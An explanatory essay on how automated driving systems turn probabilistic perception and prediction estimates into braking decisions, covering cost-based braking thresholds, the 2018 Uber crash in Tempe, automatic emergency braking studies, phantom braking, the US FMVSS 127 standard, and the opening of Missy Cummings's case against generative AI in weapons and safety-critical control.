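# Should a machine act on a probability when a wrong prediction can kill?

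## How an estimate becomes a braking command

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, at least on certain roads. It can only estimate the facts that matter most, such as whether the shape ahead is a person and whether that person will step into the road. It makes these estimates from sensor data, then steers and brakes based on them. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a function in ordinary cars, has the narrower job of braking when a collision appears imminent. Some aircraft systems and weapons also act on estimates.

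All of these systems are statistical. They produce estimates learned from data or computed from a probability model. Some of the estimates will be wrong, and a wrong one can kill. Some critics conclude that statistical systems should not control lethal actions. Others answer that the machine should weigh explicit probabilities and harms, because refusing to act on an estimate also harms people. Many safety engineers would let the estimate control the car, but only within fixed safety rules.

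Braking is a useful case for this dispute because errors in both directions can hurt people. A car that fails to brake for a real hazard, which engineers call a miss or false negative, can hit a pedestrian. If the car brakes hard for a hazard that is not there, which is a false alarm or false positive, a truck may hit it from behind. Rueß and Burton (2022) warn in *Safe AI* that wrongful emergency braking might cause severe harm.

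### From sensor data to a plan

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as having three stages. Perception detects what is around the car, prediction estimates where it will go over the next several seconds, and planning chooses what the car will do. A control layer then turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead.

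The sensors record the pedestrian as camera pixels, distances from lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) and speeds from radar. A detector, usually a neural network, searches these measurements for objects, draws a box around each one it finds and gives it a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It also splits its confidence among classes, perhaps 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for something else. These numbers are true probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the predictions it scores at 0.9 are correct.

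The detector processes each frame mostly independently, so a tracker matches each box with one in the previous frame and estimates the object's speed and direction from the change in position. The tracker can also keep track of an object through a limited number of missed detections. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

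The prediction stage then gives a probability to each path the person might take, say 0.90 for staying put, 0.08 for walking along the kerb and 0.02 for stepping out. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual limit of such forecasts at about 3.3 seconds, the time a car moving at 30 metres per second takes to cover the 100-metre range of its lidar.

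At this point, the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving platform, receives a message describing each object. The format published by the Autoware Foundation includes a probability that the object exists, a probability for each class, a position with a covariance (a measure of how widely the true position may vary around the estimate), and up to ten predicted paths, each with its own confidence. Cars on public roads have used much the same process. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes software that classified each object and generated several possible paths from the object's typical goal and its tracking history.

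The planner then compares actions (keep going, ease off, brake hard). For each action, it scores how bad the result would be under each predicted path, multiplies each score by the path's weight and adds up the results. It picks the action with the lowest total, called the expected cost. The scores must include more than collision risk because, as McAllister and colleagues note, a car that minimised only that risk would never move.

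Working planners often treat collisions separately from other penalties. The planner in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) penalizes leaving the route and jerky control, averaging these penalties over all the predicted paths. It sets no penalty for collisions. Instead, it draws a keep-out region around each predicted position of another vehicle, just large enough that staying outside it guarantees a chosen probability of no collision at that step. Someone still has to trade safety against progress when choosing that probability.

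### Systems trained end to end

Separate stages are easy to test and repair, but they work together poorly. A detector trained separately learns to find objects whether or not they matter to the drive. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a perception system that learns to outline the clouds as carefully as the vehicle immediately ahead. End-to-end training addresses this by adjusting all the stages together, using errors in the final driving plan to correct perception as well.

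In the narrowest sense, "end to end" means a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, as early systems did. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that most current designs keep a good deal of internal structure. UniAD, a design they treat as a turning point, still detects objects, tracks them, maps the road and predicts motion, but its designers organised these tasks around the planning objective. *To New Beginnings* (2025) surveys intermediate systems that merge detection, tracking and prediction into one module and leave planning outside it.

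Commercial systems have moved the same way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its current model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but the model still outputs explicit representations of objects, which a separate onboard layer uses to check the proposed path. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design after finding it hard to express human values in code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

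A network that learns to imitate drivers, or to earn reward in simulation, does not have to contain any line of code that compares a probability with a threshold (the value above which the system acts). It still trades misses against false alarms. How it balances them depends on the drivers it copied or the rewards its engineers set, and an outsider can work out that balance only by watching what the car does.

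### What "probabilistic" means

A trained network is a statistical system, but its output is normally deterministic. Training has fixed its weights, and at run time it multiplies and adds. If it processes the same frame twice, with the arithmetic done in the same order, it returns exactly the same score. Some software lets the order of the additions vary, which can change the final digits, and a few methods add randomness on purpose. McAllister and colleagues describe one that switches off random parts of the network on repeated runs and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

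"Probabilistic" describes what the output means. A weight of 0.02 on the path into the road means that the person steps out in about two of every hundred situations that look like this one to the system. The uncertainty is about what the pedestrian will do. The car's response to a given input may be entirely predictable, even when it is wrong. If a certain pattern of light makes the network score a pedestrian at 0.0001, it will do so every time that pattern appears, so running the calculation again won't reveal the error.

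Writers also call these systems "likelihood-based", using "likelihood" in its everyday sense of probability. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for how probable the observed data would be if a hypothesis were true. McAllister and colleagues use "likelihood function" in the statistical sense for the model of a sensor.

### When to brake

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, C_miss the loss from not braking when it is real, and C_false the loss from braking when it is not. In the simplest version, a correct decision has zero loss.

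| | Hazard is real (probability *p*) | No hazard (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | C_false |
| Do not brake | C_miss | 0 |

Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The car should therefore brake when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form that allows a cost in all four cells, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the form used here. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so the unit can be dollars, injuries or anything else. A system that acts on whichever answer is more probable uses a threshold of 50%, which treats a dead pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad.

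Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for braking is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%, so the car should brake hard for a person who is 99.8% likely to stay on the kerb. The same logic applies in Elkan's banking example, where a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

The table assumes that braking fully averts the harm, but often it does not. If braking would prevent only half the harm, the benefit of braking falls to 499.5 and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. If the car is so close that braking would change almost nothing, the threshold becomes very high.

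A real car can also brake gently. Suppose gentle braking carries a loss of 0.1 when it isn't needed and prevents half the harm when it is, while hard braking still prevents all of it. By the same comparison, the car should begin to slow at a probability of about 0.02% and brake hard above about 0.18%. Much everyday caution, such as lifting off the throttle near a school, falls between those two thresholds.

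The figure of 999 is a judgement about how much disturbance and risk to everyone else on the road one pedestrian's safety is worth. Someone has to choose it, because the formula works with any number.

### Rare hazards and frequent decisions

A car that makes ten braking decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of one per million decisions, which would be excellent in most other uses of machine learning, it would still brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving.

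If real hazards occur once in every ten million decisions and the system catches 99% of them, then over ten million decisions it will produce about ten false alarms and 0.99 true ones. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

Under the rule, the car should still brake, because when the alarm sounds the probability of a real hazard is 9%, ninety times the 0.1% threshold. In the units used above, obeying every alarm over those ten million decisions causes about 10 units of harm through needless stops and prevents about 989. Passengers and the drivers behind might not put up with such a car, and if they would not, a false alarm does more harm than the 1 unit assumed.

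The same arithmetic applies to a model's confidence score, which can be much higher than the real probability of a hazard. Developers often train on data in which hazards are far more common than on the road, since a network learns little about hazards if they make up only one in ten million examples. Elkan proves that when only the base rate (the share of real cases among all cases) changes, the predicted odds change by the same factor as the base-rate odds. Suppose a model trained on data in which half of the examples were hazards gives a score of 99.9%. On a road where one decision in ten million involves a hazard, that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.01%, which is below the threshold for hard braking.

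### Frames that fail together

These sums count decisions, but a detector's errors in successive frames may not be independent. Suppose that a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames. In the tracking example, fourteen misses in a row end in a crash. If the errors were independent, the chance of that many misses in a row would be one in a hundred trillion. But if the detector misses the pedestrian because their dark coat blends into a dark hedge, it will keep missing them for as long as they are in front of the hedge.

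Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a system that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car and so misjudges its speed. If rain or snow disturbs the sensor, one can treat the errors as independent. If the car's reflective surface causes the problem, it recurs in every frame. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise predicts that a system that overestimates a distance in one frame is more likely to do so in the next.

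Some perception errors in recorded drives last many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of existing perception software with the ground-truth annotations in two public datasets. In one case the software reported a phantom object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds (39 frames). Braking for it would never have been hard, but would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. In another case the software missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

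An average error rate doesn't show how long each error lasts. At ten decisions a second, a 19-second phantom detection spans 190 decisions, so a false-alarm rate of one per million decisions could mean a brief jolt every 28 hours or one long episode every 5,300 hours. In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the duration of the non-detection intervals affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did. A car could get by with a poor detector as long as those intervals were short.

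### The price of another look

When a detection is doubtful, the system can wait for more frames. A few more will expose many false alarms if the errors are at least partly independent, but the car covers more distance while the system waits.

At 45 mph a car travels about 20 metres in one second. Once the brakes are fully applied, it takes about 29 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration that Uber's software allowed in the Tempe car. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, a car that brakes fully at once stops with 11 metres to spare. If the car waits one second before braking, it has 20 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph.

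Real brakes also take time to reach full force. According to the NTSB, Uber's software limited how fast deceleration could rise to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and needs about 42 metres to stop instead of 29, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

Waiting therefore carries its own risk and should be compared with the other actions. It helps only if what the car learns could change how it drives. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) calculates this benefit by sampling several plausible versions of the scene, computing the planning cost in each, and estimating how far that cost would fall if the uncertainty were removed. If the car would drive the same way whether the object by the wall is a bin or a box, there is no reason to find out which it is. Many perception errors seem similarly harmless. Kaul and colleagues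 found that between 65% and 93% of the errors they scored fell below their thresholds for a critical error, though they present the scores as a way to screen failures, not as a substitute for testing how a car drives.

### Passing uncertainty from stage to stage

The braking rule needs a probability, but an earlier stage can discard it before it reaches the planner. The central complaint of McAllister and colleagues in 2017 was that deep-learning components commonly passed on a single answer, such as "car, in the straight-ahead lane", which the next component treated as fact. They argued that each stage should pass on its uncertainty with its output, and that the next stage should be able to use both. Because the controls need a definite command, the system must eventually commit to a single answer, but they wanted it to do so only at the end of the chain.

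Their example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the automated car's path. The perception stage detects the car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception assigns a 95% probability to the straight-ahead lane and 5% to the turning lane. Suppose also that cars in the turning lane cut across nine times in ten, and cars in the other lane once in 2,000. If perception reports only the more likely lane, the prediction stage computes a 0.05% chance of a turn, which is below a braking threshold of 0.1%, so the automated car doesn't brake. If perception reports both probabilities, the chance comes to about 4.5% and the automated car brakes, even though the sensor data and the harm from each possible error are the same.

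McAllister and colleagues distinguished two sources of uncertainty that such a system should carry forward. One is ambiguity in the data, as with an over-exposed image. The other is the limits of the model's training, and this uncertainty grows when a scene differs from anything the model was trained on. They knew of no work that fed perception uncertainty into scene prediction, and they expected computing this in real time to be extremely hard.

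*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes later methods that feed perception's internal features directly to the predictor, remove error-prone steps such as tracking, or give the predictor explicit probabilities. The last approach is closest to the 2017 proposal, and Shah, McAllister and colleagues tested a version of it in simulated traffic. They ran the same planner with two predictors of nearly identical design, only one of which, HAICU, could take class probabilities as an input. At an 8-second horizon, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with the other predictor on a combined measure of driving quality. A crude baseline that assumed every vehicle would hold its speed and direction scored 0.72.

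HAICU had no class probabilities to work with in this comparison, because the simulator's data contain none. Its advantage must come from earlier training on data that did include them, and Shah and colleagues credit the better shape of its predicted distributions. HAICU was worse than its rival at predicting exact positions in these scenes. With a 3-second horizon, its lead over the crude baseline shrank to 0.72 against 0.70, well within the margin of error. The result is decent evidence that a planner's performance depends on the quality of the probabilities it uses, but it does not measure how much a car gains on the road when its perception stage passes on its uncertainty about the object ahead.

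## Missed hazards and false alarms: the Tempe crash and automatic emergency braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the driving system recorded no sensor faults. According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

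For most of that time, the software predicted her path incorrectly. When it finally detected a collision course, its rules stopped it from braking hard.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg from the car's recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
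| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

To predict an object's path, the software assigned it a goal based on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

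Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, the positions it had already recorded. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but with each new label the software treated her as an object with no history. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal attached to it was in the wrong direction, because vehicles and bicycles are supposed to travel along lanes and not across them.

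Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept detecting them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

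Mislabelling a person with a bicycle at night is an ordinary perception error. It became dangerous because the software's forecast of her movement depended so heavily on the label. A tracker can detect that an object is crossing the road at walking pace without identifying it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. This would work only if the object stayed still. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in the car's path, so the plan no longer worked and the software identified an emergency.

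### One second of withheld braking

Uber limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Both limits were below what the car could do. Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that stretch of road.

The software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more braking than these limits allowed. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The system did not sound an alert when the delay began.

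If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

Together, these rules meant that if a real person stayed in the car's path, the car would almost inevitably give only an alert and slow gently. An emergency was by definition a collision that the permitted braking could not prevent. One second later the car would be closer, so the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision unless the hazard moved away or proved to be false.

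This happened in Tempe, where action suppression ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert then sounded, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour by then, mostly for a right turn on its route.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of each rule's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. If it had begun braking then within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, because deceleration could build up only slowly. Uber adopted a new limit after the crash, letting deceleration build up at 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Stopping completely in that distance would have taken almost all the available grip.

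A pedestrian's risk of death rises sharply with impact speed. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that the average risk is about 10% at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. A rule that allows hard braking only when it can prevent a crash entirely gives no weight to the lower risk of death in a slower impact.

Uber told investigators that it adopted action suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. The NTSB does not report how many, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

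Still, a fixed delay is a crude remedy because it holds back braking for one second whether the evidence is a single doubtful frame or, as here, an object the sensors had been detecting for more than four seconds. The software had been wrong about what Herzberg was and where she was going, but by then there was little reason to doubt that something solid was there. The car also travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

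### Bad estimates and bad rules for acting

The timeline suggests that the Tempe crash was a failure of estimation as well as perception. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from Herzberg and could still have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on braking. It kept going because its software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. From about 2.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop under those limits, and the outcome depended increasingly on how hard its designers allowed it to brake.

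A simulation by Volvo shows how much the braking rules mattered. The SUV came from the factory with its own AEB, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision course, and would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

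Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the real car would probably have done worse. Under those assumptions, Volvo's system detected the danger more than a second before Uber's did, but began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Braking that late could still have prevented the death, or at least made it much less likely.

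Better estimates might also have prevented the crash. Uber reran it in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself and already knew the details of the crash, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

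After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also shortened action suppression in steps and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one, and Volvo's AEB stayed on as a backup.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software has more time to check before it must brake. Those tests could not show whether the same rules would produce an acceptable rate of false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

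The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

### How perception errors reach the brakes

Losing an object's history can cause a crash even when the object's label is not in question. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car with two simple controllers. One kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the other braked hard when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. They interfered with the perception data the controllers received to imitate the effects of objects placed on the road to fool lidar.

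When the car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The vehicle reappeared before those crashes, but the controller treated it as new, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The car had no collisions in the same scenario with normal perception.

The researchers also simulated false alarms. When they inserted a phantom obstacle, the car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs. Most of the phantoms that triggered a stop lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Nothing hit the car in these simulations, but the gap to other traffic often became dangerously short.

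The mechanism is more informative than the exact rates. The researchers injected these errors, so the percentages don't estimate how often real cars fail. Some of the baseline figures are also hard to reconcile, since emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of normal runs even though the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, above the threshold for braking.

One remedy that Ganiuly and colleagues tested was to require a detection to persist briefly before the car makes an emergency stop. This resembles action suppression but is milder. A 0.3-second check would have screened out most of the phantom obstacles that caused false braking, but it would also have delayed the response to every real obstacle that had just appeared. A single waiting time is unlikely to suit all speeds.

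A more accurate detector could reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) tested whether better perception leads to better decisions. They ran the same detector on recorded road scenes at low and high image resolution, then passed each set of detections to the same driving software. Their braking controller kept speed, slowed down or braked hard depending on the objects detected in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. They scored it for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing its commands.

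Across the main tests, which also covered other planners, most upgrades did not change the score. Of those that did, between 34% and 62% made it worse. In the largest braking test, with about 34,000 frames from 850 scenes, the higher resolution changed the score in only 8.5% of frames and made it worse in 47% of those. Using the higher resolution on every frame reduced the total loss by about 1%, with a margin of error from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction.

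One of their examples shows how this can happen. The low-resolution detector missed a bus that was outside the car's path. The high-resolution detector found it, but the software misjudged its position from the single camera image and placed it in the path, so the controller braked hard. Detecting the bus led to a worse decision because it exposed the software's error in estimating position.

Better perception can still help. On another dataset, KITTI, using the higher resolution throughout cut the braking loss by 52%, although about a third of the changes were still harmful. On the 850 scenes, choosing frames with perfect hindsight could have removed 31% of the loss by upgrading no more than one frame in five. Real cars don't have that hindsight, so Cong and Luong trained methods to predict which frames were worth upgrading. These recovered part of the gain, but most lost their advantage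 once the researchers counted the methods' own computing time.

The study scored one decision at a time against recorded scenes, so a bad command could not affect what happened next. The researchers also ran simulations in which events played out. In the 70 simulated cases where the upgrade changed the safety result, the single-decision score predicted the direction of the change only 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. They also used general-purpose detectors not tuned for driving. The results are a good reason to test perception and braking together, but they do not show that improved sensors would make commercial cars more dangerous.

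### What automatic braking does on the road

Unlike these simulations, AEB can be studied through years of crashes involving ordinary cars with and without the system. It is also now close to universal in the United States. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

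In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates and found that cars with both AEB and forward collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often than cars without them, and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. The equipped cars were hit from behind about 20% more often, as one would expect if some of them braked too abruptly for the drivers behind to stop in time. Even so, the systems prevented many crashes that human drivers would otherwise have caused.

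The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less consistent. Cicchino found in 2022 that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Roughly three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool data with the US government, reported in 2025 that pedestrian AEB had reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%, while AEB had reduced rear-end crashes by 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

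These results come from systems that usually intervene late. The driver is supposed to brake first, so AEB can wait until a collision is almost certain and still do much good. If it misses a hazard, an attentive driver may still respond. A driverless car has no driver to catch what it misses, and it has to respond to much weaker signs of danger. The success of AEB is therefore strong evidence that acting on an estimate can reduce harm, but it is less useful for deciding how a driverless car should set its threshold.

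#### Phantom braking

When a car brakes for no visible reason, drivers call it "phantom braking". In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking while driver-assistance features were in use. That month it opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that their automatic emergency braking had activated with nothing ahead.

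Trucks, which are much heavier, have the same problem. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking press, the regulator has been investigating false AEB activations in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. It had 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truck drivers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off their brakes.

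Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never report it and some may mistake justified braking for a false alarm. The 354 complaints amount to roughly one for every 1,200 Teslas under investigation, which could mean the fault is rare, or that it is common and few drivers reported it. Complaints also don't measure how many crashes the system prevented on the same roads.

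Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, has counted about twice as many self-driving car crashes caused by false detections as by missed hazards. Her count is evidence that caution also carries risks.

But the two-to-one ratio is not evidence that these cars brake too readily. If a typical false-detection crash damages a bumper and a typical missed-detection crash injures a pedestrian, the missed-detection crashes may do far more harm even though there are fewer of them. Judging whether the cars brake too readily would also require the severity of each crash and an estimate of how many crashes the same readiness to brake prevented.

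### The US braking standard

NHTSA has tried to set that balance by law. In May 2024 it issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which sets minimum performance for AEB on new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, although at the highest speeds it need not prevent the collision.

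In the no-contact tests, the vehicle ahead may be stopped, moving slowly or braking. The fastest tests include some braking by the driver. When the driver doesn't brake, the car must avoid contact at up to 50 mph. The pedestrian tests include an adult crossing the road, a child running out from behind parked cars, and people standing or walking in the car's lane.

A standard that requires zero contact is much more demanding than one that rewards a reduction in speed, because the system must decide earlier. A car that can decelerate at 9 metres per second squared must start braking about 0.6 seconds before the projected collision at 25 mph, 1.2 seconds at 50 mph and 1.5 seconds at 62 mph. Sensing and brake build-up add to those times. At higher speeds, an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle when the system must act, or the vehicle ahead may be about to turn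 off, so acting earlier means braking more often for collisions that would not have happened.

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both, the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. These are sensible checks, since a metal plate can look like an obstacle to radar and parked cars can seem to be in the way. They don't cover overpass shadows, guardrails on curves or most of the other things that drivers complain about.

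They also can't measure a low rate of false alarms. Ten passes over the plate without false braking would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that brakes wrongly one time in four. Showing that a car brakes falsely less than once in thousands of hours would take a very large amount of ordinary driving. The standard therefore tests collision avoidance in more detail than false braking. A manufacturer could pass by making its system more sensitive, though the risk of recalls and angry customers would discourage this.

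NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The agency put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. These forecasts of what better systems would add depend on how well cars that pass on a test track perform in traffic.

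The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. It objects most to the 62 mph requirement, and predicts that compliant cars will brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers. In June 2024, the Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider. That November, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

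Manufacturers have an obvious interest in a weaker standard, but NHTSA now accepts part of their case. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, describes preliminary tests in which model-year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In its formal notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them legally.

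NHTSA has proposed extending the automatic emergency braking deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small-volume manufacturers. The 2029 and 2030 dates stand until the agency adopts a final rule.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the decision especially confusing because the same government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Waiting leaves pedestrians exposed in the dark, where they are most likely to die, if current systems fail there, but an earlier deadline could put a new fault into millions of vehicles if cars can pass the tests only by braking too readily. NHTSA has asked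 for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

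## The case against giving statistical systems life-or-death control

NHTSA and the carmakers disagree about how readily a car should brake, but both accept letting software decide. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who counted the crashes caused by false detections, would deny that power to at least one kind of software.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings argues that generative AI should not control, direct or guide any weapon. Generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, produces text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. She would also ban it from every safety-critical system, meaning any that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. The ban would last until developers can predict when these models will hallucinate (give a partly or wholly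 made-up answer) and have real-world sites for testing them.

Cummings argues that statistical systems infer from patterns without understanding, and that nobody can foresee what errors they will make or when. She adds that uncertainty is greatest where judgement matters most, and that human supervisors are too slow to catch the errors. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

### Inference without understanding

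Cummings compared cars with chatbots in an earlier article, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A chatbot uses patterns in text to guess the next word, while a self-driving car uses patterns in labelled images to guess what is around it and how to get past. She argues that neither can grasp the context or tell whether its guess is good enough to act on.

Her example is a crash in June 2022 involving a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The car began a left turn across traffic, then braked hard in the middle of the junction because it predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn. The Prius was going too fast to turn, so it went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars.

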